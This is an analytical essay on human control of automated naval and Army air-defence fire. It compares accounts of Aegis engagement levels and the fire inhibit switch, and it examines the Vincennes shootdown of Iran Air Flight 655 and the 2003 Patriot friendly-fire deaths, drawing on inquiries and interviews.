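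Scharre's list rests on better evidence. He visited the Navy's training center, interviewed its commander and watched sailors use all four levels in turn. Singer gives no source for his list, and in the same article he makes a mistake about the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He writes that the computer marked the airliner as an F-14 fighter and that the crew trusted it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the misidentification began with an operator, who linked the airliner to a military IFF signal from a plane on the ground. Aegis detected the airliner's civilian signal soon after takeoff. Singer's error is a reason not to accept his list without a source, though it doesn't prove the list wrong.

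"Casualty" may come from a misunderstanding of naval language. In the US Navy, the word can refer to failed equipment as well as to people. *Gunnery Officer*, a Navy training course, uses "casualty configurations" for backup arrangements that let sailors control a ship's gun from somewhere other than its normal console. The Navy's specification for manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires writers to cover manual, semiautomatic and automatic pairing of weapons with threats, and then pairing "under casualty conditions." That last phrase would mean fighting with damaged or broken equipment, when people might have to do more by hand. A quick reader could mistake it for a fourth and most extreme level of automation. There is no proof that Singer's list began this way, but the explanation fits both the odd name and its place at the end.

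The specification also supports a scale that begins with manual control, as Scharre's does, but only weakly, because pairing a weapon with a threat isn't the same as firing it. The Navy has upgraded Aegis several times, so the names of the levels may have changed between the two accounts. Even so, Scharre's list is the better choice for a reader who has to choose, and "Casualty" remains unconfirmed.

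### The fire inhibit switch and the in-flight abort

Even in Auto-Special, a missile can leave the ship only if the crew has turned the key in the fire inhibit switch, which disables the weapons through hardware rather than software. According to Scharre, when a sailor inserts the key, a red light comes on and the weapons remain disabled. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and allows the weapons to fire. Turning it back or removing it disables them again. Galluch said that no voltage can then be applied to fire them.

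The switch keeps missiles in their launchers even if a badly written doctrine statement or a track mislabeled by the software leads Command and Decision to order a shot. Crews also use the switch to test their statements. When a ship arrives in a new region, the crew activates the statements with the weapons disabled and watches whether ordinary traffic would trigger a launch. If an airliner would have triggered one, the crew can rewrite the statement.

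Montgomery considers the switch part of a deliberate human break before each engagement, which puts a person in the loop rather than on the loop. That is right as long as the key stays at red until someone wants to fire. Once the key is at green and an Auto-Special statement is active, the software may fire at any track that meets the conditions, and the crew is back on the loop. The key applies to the weapons as a whole rather than to a particular track, so if an officer turns it to green for one missile and a second appears, the software can fire at the second without new permission.

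The switch also can't block one shot without blocking others. If the officer turns the key back to save a friendly jet, the ship can't launch at a cruise missile behind it either. Scharre says the switch covers all the ship's weapons, while Montgomery mentions only the vertical launchers that hold the missiles. She cites Scharre for the switch elsewhere in her paper, so her description only partly confirms his.

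A key at red blocks necessary launches as well as mistaken ones, so it can also endanger the ship. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea that has its key turned off and Aegis set to require an operator's permission. The crew reacts too slowly to incoming supersonic missiles, which hit the ship less than five seconds after the general alarm sounds. The story illustrates the danger but is not evidence of it.

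The word "auto" on a Navy ship's console doesn't by itself mean that the ship is about to shoot. *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide that isn't specifically about Aegis, describes a state of readiness in which sailors have installed the firing devices and the captain may set the fire control system to engage automatically. The crew still can't fire any weapon in this state until operators take further steps.

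The crew can destroy its own missile in flight. Galluch's team demonstrated this to Scharre in a simulator. They let the software fire in Auto-Special, then Galluch ordered an abort. A sailor pressed a button, and the simulated missile disappeared from the radar display a few seconds later.

An abort is more useful the longer the missile flies. At an average of 1,000 m/s, an interceptor takes a minute to reach an aircraft 60 km away, which may be long enough for a crew to discover a mistake and press the button. It takes five seconds to reach a target 5 km away. If the abort needs a few seconds to work, the crew would have almost no time to notice a mistake.

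### The simulator demonstration at Dahlgren

The abort came at the end of a series of mock engagements in which Galluch's team showed Scharre each of the four levels. Galluch played the ship's captain, and qualified sailors sat at the same kind of consoles they would use at sea. The Navy let Scharre report what he saw but not record the exact commands.

The team began in Manual. A simulated track appeared, and Galluch ordered the sailors to target it. Three of them worked out the firing solution, reporting each step. Galluch then told the tactical action officer to turn the key to green and gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button. The whole process took well under a minute by Scharre's watch.

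The tactical action officer turned the key back to red right after the launch. The team then activated a Semi-Auto statement and engaged another track. Command and Decision produced part of the firing solution, which cut the time by more than half. The sailors returned the key to red again before demonstrating Auto SM, for which Scharre gives no time.

For Auto-Special, the sailors activated the statement but left the key at red. When the track appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green, and Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" before a sailor announced the launch. The tactical action officer immediately turned the key back. Scharre had expected the sailors to sit back and let the software work, and he concluded that they didn't trust it.

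In the earlier example of missiles coming over the horizon, the crew had 57 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 12 seconds for the faster one. A manual shot that takes 45 seconds would be just in time for the slower missile but far too late for the faster one. Semi-Auto, at under 30 seconds, would be in time for the slower missile but might still be too late for the faster one. Auto-Special, at five heartbeats, or about four seconds at 70 beats a minute, would be in time for both.

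The comparison is rough because Scharre timed different things. In Manual he timed the whole process, including the work on the firing solution, but in Auto-Special he counted only from the order to turn the key, when the track was already on the screen and the software could have been preparing the shot. His count of heartbeats therefore excludes any time the officer would need to decide whether to turn the key. In a real attack, that decision could take longer than everything the software does.

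All of this comes from one staged demonstration, timed by one observer. The sailors knew what was coming and faced one track at a time, and a captain beside them told them what to shoot. They didn't have to work out whether a track was an airliner, and Scharre reports no equipment failures or false contacts. Galluch was also responsible for training Aegis crews, so he had a reason to show a visitor a careful team.

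The sailors' handling of the key is good evidence of what the Navy teaches, but weaker evidence of what a crew would do against ten missiles at once, because an officer who turned the key back to red after every launch would delay the next one.

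## The Vincennes shootdown and how Aegis captains have used automatic fire since

The Aegis community is cautious with the key largely because of one disaster. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the shot because his crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship, although the ship's computers had recorded the flight correctly.

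The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His investigators compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which recorded radar and computer data and the buttons most operators pressed, though not those pressed by Rogers and his two closest advisers. The US military was judging its own people, so the report's conclusions about blame call for some caution. The tapes are stronger evidence, and they contradict the crew's testimony on several important points.

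### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's radar detected the plane almost immediately, 87 km away. The ship's missiles hit it about seven minutes later.

The crew suspected the aircraft from the start, because the US command in the Gulf had told its ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The operator who supervised identification then queried the track and saw an IFF reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14 over the internal voice circuit. But the airliner was replying only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

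The investigators traced the mistake to how he had set up his query. His equipment listened for replies from one area and did not follow the track as it moved. He had pointed it at Bandar Abbas and left it there for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew more than 10 km. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the Mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport.

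The table compares the tapes with the message that the ship sent to its command after the shootdown, converted to metric units.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the ship reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, 3,900 m at launch | 2,400 m and descending |
| Speed | About 200 m/s | About 230 m/s |
| IFF | Mode III only | Mode II, with an F-14 code |
| Type of aircraft | None, because Aegis could not determine it | F-14 |

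Operators could read the aircraft's correct height as a number on their consoles, but the large screens in front of Rogers could not show height as it changed. He was also watching the boats, so he depended on what his crew told him. In the last half minute, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending. The investigators thought he might have confused its height with its distance, which was falling. Navy medical officers suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected.

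General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it determined Rogers's decision to fire, because an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked.

One of Rogers's officers told him that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. On the frigate USS Sides, which was about 33 km away and did not have Aegis, an operator correctly judged the track to be a regular Iranian passenger flight, though the officer in charge of the frigate's weapons did not recall hearing this.

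Scharre explains the F-14 report differently. In his account, an Iranian F-14 took off shortly before or after the airliner and then veered away, and the crew confused the two tracks. But Fogarty's timeline contains no F-14 in flight. The second aircraft to take off was a C-130, a military transport, and the radar detected it only as the missiles were leaving the ship, about four minutes after the crew had reported an F-14. The parked aircraft whose reply the supervisor saw may have been an F-14, but the investigators could not identify the source.

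The difference affects what the case shows about automation. If two aircraft had been flying close together, the software might have confused them too. On Fogarty's evidence, there was only one track, and the supervisor, not the software, attached the stray Mode II reply to it.

### Who ordered the shot

Rogers decided to fire, with his superiors' agreement. When the aircraft was about 52 km away, his crew told the regional command that they would engage at 37 km unless it turned back. The command agreed but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. At 37 km Rogers held his fire, partly because his crew had detected no fighter radar. The ship's radio warnings went unanswered, and a little over a minute later he turned the firing key, which appears to be an earlier name for the fire inhibit switch. The first of two missiles launched 17 seconds later.

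The report's findings do not include the engagement mode, and the declassified list of the ship's active doctrine statements is missing some items, including the first. The public record therefore does not show which of Scharre's four levels the crew was using, or whether the Navy already used those names.

The operators' actions make Auto-Special very unlikely. The officer coordinating air defense, who had not finished qualifying for that post, pressed the buttons to assign a weapon and engage, and the system repeatedly prompted him to select a weapon. The missile system supervisor also pressed a button several times to request an illuminator, and he asked for spoken confirmation of the order to engage before the launch. In the demonstration at Dahlgren, Auto-Special needed only a few seconds after the key was turned and required none of these steps. The evidence doesn't show which of the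 other three levels was in use.

The investigators did find one weapon in an automatic mode. It was one of the ship's two short-range defensive guns, and the crew had it on "hold fire". The other gun was out of order.

### Whether a doctrine statement would have held fire

Scharre draws a lesson in favor of automation. Flight 655 was on a commercial route and answering IFF queries, so in his view "Well-crafted Aegis doctrine should not have fired". Fogarty concluded more cautiously that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's Command and Decision computer had been his only source of information.

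Scharre's claim is plausible, but if it is to mean that the passengers would have lived, it needs three assumptions:

- The crew had written conditions that an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas would not meet.
- The statement either used a correct identity or did not depend on identity at all.
- Rogers would have accepted the software's decision not to fire.

Whether Aegis would have fired automatically at the airliner depends mostly on the conditions set in the doctrine statement. At 37 km from the ship, the airliner was flying toward it at about 185 m/s and a height of 3,000 m, and was labeled "assumed enemy" or "F-14". The table applies four invented statements to the airliner. Each would make Aegis fire at an approaching track that meets the conditions in the first column.

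| Conditions | Flight 655 | An attacker the statement would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 m and faster than 250 m/s | No shot | A fighter at medium height |
| Within 37 km and labeled as an enemy | Shot | An enemy with the wrong label |
| Within 37 km and replying with the F-14 code | No shot | A fighter with its transponder off |
| Within 37 km, labeled as an enemy and outside civilian airways | No shot | A fighter flying along an airway |

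Under the second statement, the software would have fired more than a minute before Rogers did. The third and fourth would have spared the airliner, but they would have protected ships poorly in the Gulf in 1988. Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened US ships that April had sent no IFF replies. Civilian airways covered at least half of the Gulf, and Vincennes was within 2 km of the center line of Flight 655's airway. Under the fourth statement, the software would not have fired on any attacker approaching along that airway.

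Under the first statement, Aegis would not have fired on the airliner, however it was labeled, because the statement is meant to stop low, fast missiles. For the same reason, Aegis would not have fired on the F-14 that the crew feared. A statement that covered fighters at medium height would have needed some other evidence to distinguish them from airliners, and in 1988 that evidence was poor.

A track's identity was an especially weak basis for an automatic rule. According to Crist, the crew entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14, so a rule that relied on that label would have repeated their mistake. Crowe pointed out that without the F-14 report the track would still have been an "assumed hostile", and he doubted that the crew would have acted differently. The "assumed hostile" label came from the command's standing guidance for all tracks from Iran, and Crist undertook to correct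 that guidance.

Vincennes had some statements active that day, including two that were supposed to alert the crew to approaching aircraft, one at 83 to 102 km and the other at 28 to 56 km. Flight 655 flew through the nearer band, but the investigators found that no target triggered an alert during the engagement. A condition missing from the declassified text may explain this, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful about predicting how a statement would have behaved from a short description.

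The assumption about Rogers is the hardest to defend. An Auto-Special statement lets the software fire, but none of Scharre's four levels lets it block a shot that the captain orders. If a perfect statement had been active, the software would not have fired, but Rogers's crew would still have told him that an F-14 was descending toward him, and he could have ordered the same shot. The statement would have saved the airliner only if he had treated the software's inaction as evidence that the aircraft was harmless.

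The shootdown is therefore better evidence for automating the display of information than for automating the decision to fire. A display showing Rogers that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted the false report that it was descending. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether a track was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, and that it disciplined nobody. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings from the inquiry, which mainly blamed the crew rather than the equipment. However, the crew's large screens did not show the change in altitude, which could have corrected their mistake.

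### How a captain prepares and controls the statements

In Captain Galluch's description of Aegis practice, which Scharre published 30 years after the shootdown, the crew exercises most of its judgment before a fight. Months before a ship deploys, the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis meet on board as a doctrine review board. They consider the ship's likely missions, intelligence about the region and the weapons an opponent there might use, and then recommend doctrine statements to the captain. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may need different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ.

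The captain approves the statements, and the crew tests them on arrival with the weapons inhibited. Such a test would have been useful near Bandar Abbas, where ships had too little current information about civilian flights, according to the US Department of Defense. But a test shows only how a statement responds to the traffic present at the time, which in a peaceful week would not have included an airliner flying into a gun battle. Scharre acknowledges that war would bring conditions the crew hadn't seen.

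Only the captain may activate a weapons statement, unless he has delegated that authority to the tactical action officer in writing as part of the ship's official orders. There are then two acts of predelegation, since the order lets the officer decide when to activate a statement and the statement lets the software determine when to fire at a particular track. If the captain has given no such order and is asleep when an attack begins, the officer can't legitimately activate a statement without reaching him.

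Montgomery heard much the same from people who had operated Aegis. They saw the decision to use lethal force as part of command and believed a human, normally the commanding officer, should always make it. Her interviews support Galluch on this principle, but they don't show how often captains sign written delegations or what those documents permit.

The practice of restricting authority to senior people predates the 1988 shootdown. Rogers's standing orders, which he signed that January, allowed only him and the tactical action officer to release weapons. His crew followed that rule, but it did not protect the airliner because the person with the authority had the wrong information. The rule ensures that an experienced officer decides, but experience is less useful when the officer has no time to check what he hears. Galluch, for example, had 18 years of service and had served on three Aegis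 ships before he took command of one.

Hawley told Scharre that the Navy had spent heavily on learning how to avoid another Vincennes, and that its leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about a repeat. He also thought that Aegis crews learned more from daily work at sea than Patriot crews did from watching quiet skies. Scharre reported in 2018 that no similar accident had happened since 1988, but an Aegis crew shot down a US Navy jet in 2024. The long period without an accident is better evidence that crews were careful than that automatic fire is safe, because if Galluch's practice was typical, the statements were switched off for most of that time.

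### Saturation packages

Galluch's crews grouped their statements into non-saturation packages, for when there was time to examine each track, and saturation packages, for when so many weapons might arrive that operators could not keep up. Auto-Special belongs mainly in the saturation packages. Scharre does not list the contents of either kind, but non-saturation packages presumably rely on the levels at which a person must approve the shot.

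The point at which a crew becomes saturated depends on a simple division:

tracks the crew can handle in turn = time available ÷ time per shot.

With the timings already given, a crew has time for one manual shot against missiles flying at 300 m/s, or about two shots in Semi-Auto. This fits Galluch's own view that manual control "works well if it's one or two missiles or threats". At 900 m/s, by this measure, a single missile is enough to saturate the crew. (These are rough figures, and a real crew can work on several tracks at once.)

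Other work also takes up the crew's attention. Galluch described a watch of ten or twelve people who might be controlling fighters, fighting patrol boats and launching a helicopter when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. "You can miss things coming in", he said, and in that situation he would want the automation.

Vincennes was in a similar situation on the morning of 3 July 1988, except that no missiles were coming in. Rogers was fighting patrol boats, had a helicopter in the air and expected an air attack. A captain in his position might reasonably have considered activating a saturation package, and if it had included a broad statement about enemy aircraft, the software could have fired at Flight 655 without waiting for him. The crew was overloaded, but only one aircraft was approaching. Automatic fire can help a crew that has too many real missiles to handle, but it can't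 resolve doubt about what a single track is.

This is one reason Galluch normally sailed with no weapons statement active. He told Scharre that he was comfortable spending months that way in the Gulf, as long as the statements were tested and ready. A ship would activate them if it expected a fight. Until then, an active statement adds some risk of an accidental launch for little benefit, because the crew can fire manually in under a minute and activate prepared statements in seconds.

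### The dispute over peacetime restraint

The opposing argument is that a ship may not know it is in a fight until the missiles are close. Montgomery set her fictional attack in the South China Sea for this reason. Her destroyer, USS Nitze, is asserting the right of ships to sail near Fiery Cross Reef, where China has installed supersonic anti-ship missiles. The US Navy routinely carries out such operations. When a real destroyer passed the reef in 2016, China sent three warships and two fighter jets in response. Montgomery calls this a "gray zone" between peace and war, where peacetime rules and habits still apply even though the weapons nearby are those of a major war.

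She argues that policymakers who insist on human judgment assume people will have time to use it. She also argues that a person in the loop can't make up for a system that crews don't trust, since people under time pressure are unreliable too. The Vincennes shootdown supports this second point, because the crew misjudged the airliner even though the ship's computers had tracked it correctly.

According to Galluch, a crew can activate its statements in seconds, but whether that is quick enough depends on how much warning the crew gets. Suppose a missile flies low at three times the speed of sound, about 1,020 m/s, and the radar first detects it at 25 km. It will arrive in about 25 seconds. Tracking, the interceptor's flight and the missile's last 5 km take up about 15 of those, as in the earlier example of missiles coming over the horizon, which leaves the crew about ten. If activating the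 statements takes three seconds, and turning the key and launching take four more, the crew has about three seconds to recognize the attack and decide.

An alert tactical action officer with written authority might manage that, but one who had to call the captain first would not. If the statement was already active and only the key was at red, the officer would have six seconds instead of three, which is still very little time to judge whether a track is real.

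Galluch's reply is much stronger when there is some warning, because a crew that hears of a launch from another ship, or sees an opponent preparing to attack, can activate the package before any missile appears. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely a first shot without warning is. Montgomery puts the chance of China firing first only at "greater-than-zero", and notes that China has given no sign of intending to use lethal force against such patrols.

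She also argues that crews who spend years learning to trust human judgment over the machine would have to do the reverse when a war began. An officer may hesitate to switch to automatic mode, even though it takes only the press of a button.

Montgomery's story doesn't show how many seconds the crew lost by keeping a person in the loop, because she doesn't specify when the radar first detected the attack. The crew does launch interceptors at some of the incoming missiles before others hit.

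In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark, which did not have Aegis, failed to stop two missiles from an Iraqi jet, and 37 sailors died. Afterward US commanders told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons Rogers decided to fire on the airliner 14 months later, so the pressure to prevent another such attack had contributed to the shootdown.

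The two kinds of mistake involve different targets. An airliner can look like a fighter on radar, but it can't fly just above the sea at three times the speed of sound. A captain who feared a surprise attack could activate one narrow statement for very fast, very low missiles and leave every decision about aircraft to people. That would address much of Montgomery's concern with little risk of another Flight 655. The remaining danger is that a false radar contact or a badly written limit causes a launch in peacetime. Near Fiery Cross Reef, even a missile that hit nothing could be serious, because Montgomery warns that China might mistake an accidental launch for an attack.

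## Patriot's move to automatic mode and the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

Aegis captains seem to have kept automatic fire off most of the time after 1988, but Patriot crews came to rely on it. They switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War to stop Iraqi Scuds, and the Army was still using it when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Within two weeks, Patriot missiles had destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen.

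### Patriot against Scuds in 1991

The Scud is a ballistic missile, and Hawley argues that semi-automatic mode gave crews too little help against such a target. Some rough timings show the problem. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, gives a flight time of six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Scud. He allows 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer to check the track, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and send data to the interceptor. That makes 50 to 100 seconds, which sounds comfortable. But the battery can't reach the missile for most of its flight. If a Scud comes down at 2,000 m/s, it covers the last 60 km in 30 seconds, so an officer who starts checking only then may be too late. (The speed and distance are illustrative.)

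Hawley and colleagues call switching to automatic mode for a ballistic missile "trading control", a term from Sheridan. The operator hands the job to the computer instead of sharing it, and must then know when to take it back. The handover looked safe with Scuds because no friendly aircraft flies a ballistic missile's path.

How well Patriot worked is disputed. Hawley and colleagues wrote that in both Gulf wars it successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode", but that success is much less certain for 1991. In *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999), Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues reviewed the debate over two official Army studies and the conflicting work of two MIT scientists. One of the scientists, Theodore Postol, told a House committee in April 1992 that optical evidence indicated high miss rates. Bertuccelli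 quotes him as putting the intercept rate at "possibly even 0%".

Intercepts were hard to confirm partly because a PAC-2 missile explodes near its target, so an explosion in the sky doesn't prove that the fragments destroyed the warhead. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted in a review of Patriot's later performance that the Scuds of 1991 also broke up in flight. The warhead was then one of several falling pieces.

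Even a perfect record against Scuds would not have shown how often the software mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 of close calls in automatic mode, when the software misclassified or misidentified tracks, though none ended in a shootdown.

In Hawley's view, the Army came home "very full of itself", and its pride led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. The Army used less experienced crews and cut their training, even though some of the same kinds of mistakes appeared in later operational tests. This is one critic's account, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

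### Hawley's 1992 warning

In 1992 Hawley was working on a project for the Army's air defense school at Fort Bliss, Texas. By then he had read much of the research on how people supervise automated systems, and he concluded that the Army was "headed for trouble" if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He urged caution to the people who developed the system and its training, but didn't persuade them. He then set out the research in a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, which he didn't publish at the time. The project ended late that year and he moved on to other work.

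The version that he and his colleagues published in 2005 refers to the shootdowns of 2003, so it doesn't show exactly what he wrote in 1992. Hawley's 1994 report, which proposed adjustable automation, is a better check because it covers work done between October 1992 and September 1993. He warned that operators who hand tasks to a computer can lose track of the situation and, over time, lose their skills. They may then notice an abnormal event late and take too long to decide what to do. He added that the problems caused by badly designed automation often become clearest during critical events. He still wanted to keep automation because he thought there was too little time to manage without it.

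After the 2003 war, Hawley gave the old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A warrant officer from the investigating team told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. That is probably an overstatement. If the paper resembled the 1994 report, it predicted how crews would behave when the software was wrong. It is less likely to have predicted that the software would mistake a descending jet for a missile, or that radars would produce tracks of missiles that didn't exist. Hawley says that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors people will make, but not when or how often. The warning could still have been useful, because the Army could have started training crews to question tracks without knowing when errors would occur.

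### What the crews faced in 2003

The coalition sent up to 40 American Patriot fire units and 22 from four other countries. According to the Defense Science Board, their job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft but could fire in self-defense at an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The operating procedure was "largely automatic".

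Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles hurt anyone in the coalition forces. This result is more certain than the one from 1991 because sensors observed the engagements.

The crews already had reason to doubt the software. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, lived with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait in the weeks before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes soldiers watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The software sometimes labeled friendly aircraft as missiles, but more often it displayed missiles where there was nothing.

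Raytheon's trainer couldn't reproduce these false tracks on the equipment, so the crews couldn't practice recognizing them. A battery in Jordan had had similar trouble before the war, but according to an internal Army document quoted by Riggs, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about it. Some crews knew that the software could be wrong, but they had no reliable way to tell when.

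Three cases of mistaken identity followed.

| | RAF Tornado | US Air Force F-16 | US Navy F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local date in 2003 | 23 March | 25 March | 2 April |
| Deaths | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistake | Jet taken for an anti-radiation missile | Patriot radar taken for an enemy radar | Jet or false track taken for a ballistic missile |
| Patriot's mode | Not public | Not public | Automatic for ballistic missiles |
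| Time to decide | About a minute | Not public | Seconds, exact number not public |
| Who acted | A lieutenant decided to fire | The pilot fired at the radar | An officer ordered launchers to ready, and the software fired |

### The Tornado

The fullest account of the first case is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain). It had just begun to descend and was at about 5,500 m when the Patriot missile hit, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

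The battery's display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile flying directly toward the crew. The software's criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a jet descending toward a nearby base matched them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A reply in Mode 4, the secure mode, would have prevented the shot. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

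The crew had about one minute, and a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training had to decide whether to fire. Her battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. She asked other units whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might not have been in a position to detect it.

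The board thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the lieutenant couldn't know this, and if she had waited, a real missile could have destroyed the radar and possibly killed her crew. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered general threats and included little on recognizing false alarms.

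The British summary doesn't give the engagement mode, but its statement that the crew "launched the missile" suggests semi-automatic mode. Bertuccelli marks the 2003 shootdowns as "believed" to have happened in automatic mode, but gives no evidence. Hawley's remark that units could "remain" in automatic mode after the Tornado was shot down implies that at least some were already using it. These sources don't establish which mode the lieutenant's battery was using.

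The American and British findings emphasized different causes. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the training and the battery's isolation.

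The Tornado's route was also in dispute. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a report that the aircraft had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The British board later found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that these procedures didn't take the Patriot batteries' positions into account. The board's finding deserves more weight because the board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

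The lieutenant stayed at her post, and investigators later cleared her of wrongdoing. Her battery made nearly half of Patriot's successful shots against Iraqi missiles during the war. The crew's habit of firing promptly on the software's label therefore helped it do its main job but also contributed to the two deaths.

### The F-16

In the next case, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar. According to Bertuccelli's slides, the radar "illuminated" the jet on 25 March. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* likewise reported that a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the jet. The pilot took the radar for part of an enemy missile system and fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the lieutenant had thought was coming at her. Nobody was hurt.

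Patriot didn't fire, so its engagement mode didn't cause the damage, though a pilot who had just heard about the Tornado might well have feared that mode. The case matters more as evidence of how little American units knew about one another. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, Aegis and AWACS radar aircraft often lacked the links needed to exchange information and match their tracks, even though people assumed they did so routinely. The Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own battalion.

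### The launcher-standby workaround and the F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a check before another missile was fired. According to Hawley, units could leave the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Crews were also ordered to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles. Firing at an anti-radiation missile then required two human actions, readying a launcher and approving the engagement, while firing at a ballistic missile only required readying a launcher.

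By the test of silence, the workaround put a person back in the loop, much as the red firing key did in the Dahlgren demonstration. The officer at Dahlgren knew that turning the key would fire a missile, but a Patriot officer normally brought launchers to ready only to prepare for a shot. Under the workaround, that order became a command to fire, though its name stayed the same.

Using semi-automatic mode for ballistic missiles as well would have given commanders their second look with less risk of confusion. Hawley doesn't say why they didn't, but they may have wanted to keep the speed of automatic fire once the launchers were ready.

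Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command center, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. Each report made the others more believable, and the operators became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

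At the command center, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either didn't know or forgot this under pressure. As soon as a launcher was ready, the software fired. Two missiles hit one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported by the Post, the command center instead ordered the launch of two missiles. That would mean an officer deliberately ordered a shot at a target he had misidentified, whereas in Hawley's version nobody deliberately ordered the shot. Riggs supports Hawley's version, citing unnamed sources who told him that an officer ordered the launchers up to "operate", another name for ready, which set off an automated launch. Hawley's version is more likely because it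 explains how the order produced a launch, while the published summary may have shortened the story. The full investigation would be needed to settle it.

The accounts also differ on what the crews were tracking. Central Command said the crews mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to interference affecting the radar. The PAC-3 missiles flew to where the supposed missile should have been, switched on their seekers, found no missile and homed in on White's jet nearby.

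If Hawley is right, White could not have prevented the shot by identifying himself. His transponder was working and Patriot's display showed his jet as an aircraft, but the software was firing at a different track. The interference probably came from another Patriot radar, because the batteries were strung out along the road to Baghdad instead of spread over a wide area. A second battery's report was also weaker confirmation than it seemed, because two batteries affected by the same interference could both report a missile that neither had detected.

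### Whether the tactical director should have stopped the missiles

An Army board of inquiry later recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand. According to Hawley, the board thought there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the finding "an obvious example of hindsight bias". Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation apparently wasn't followed.

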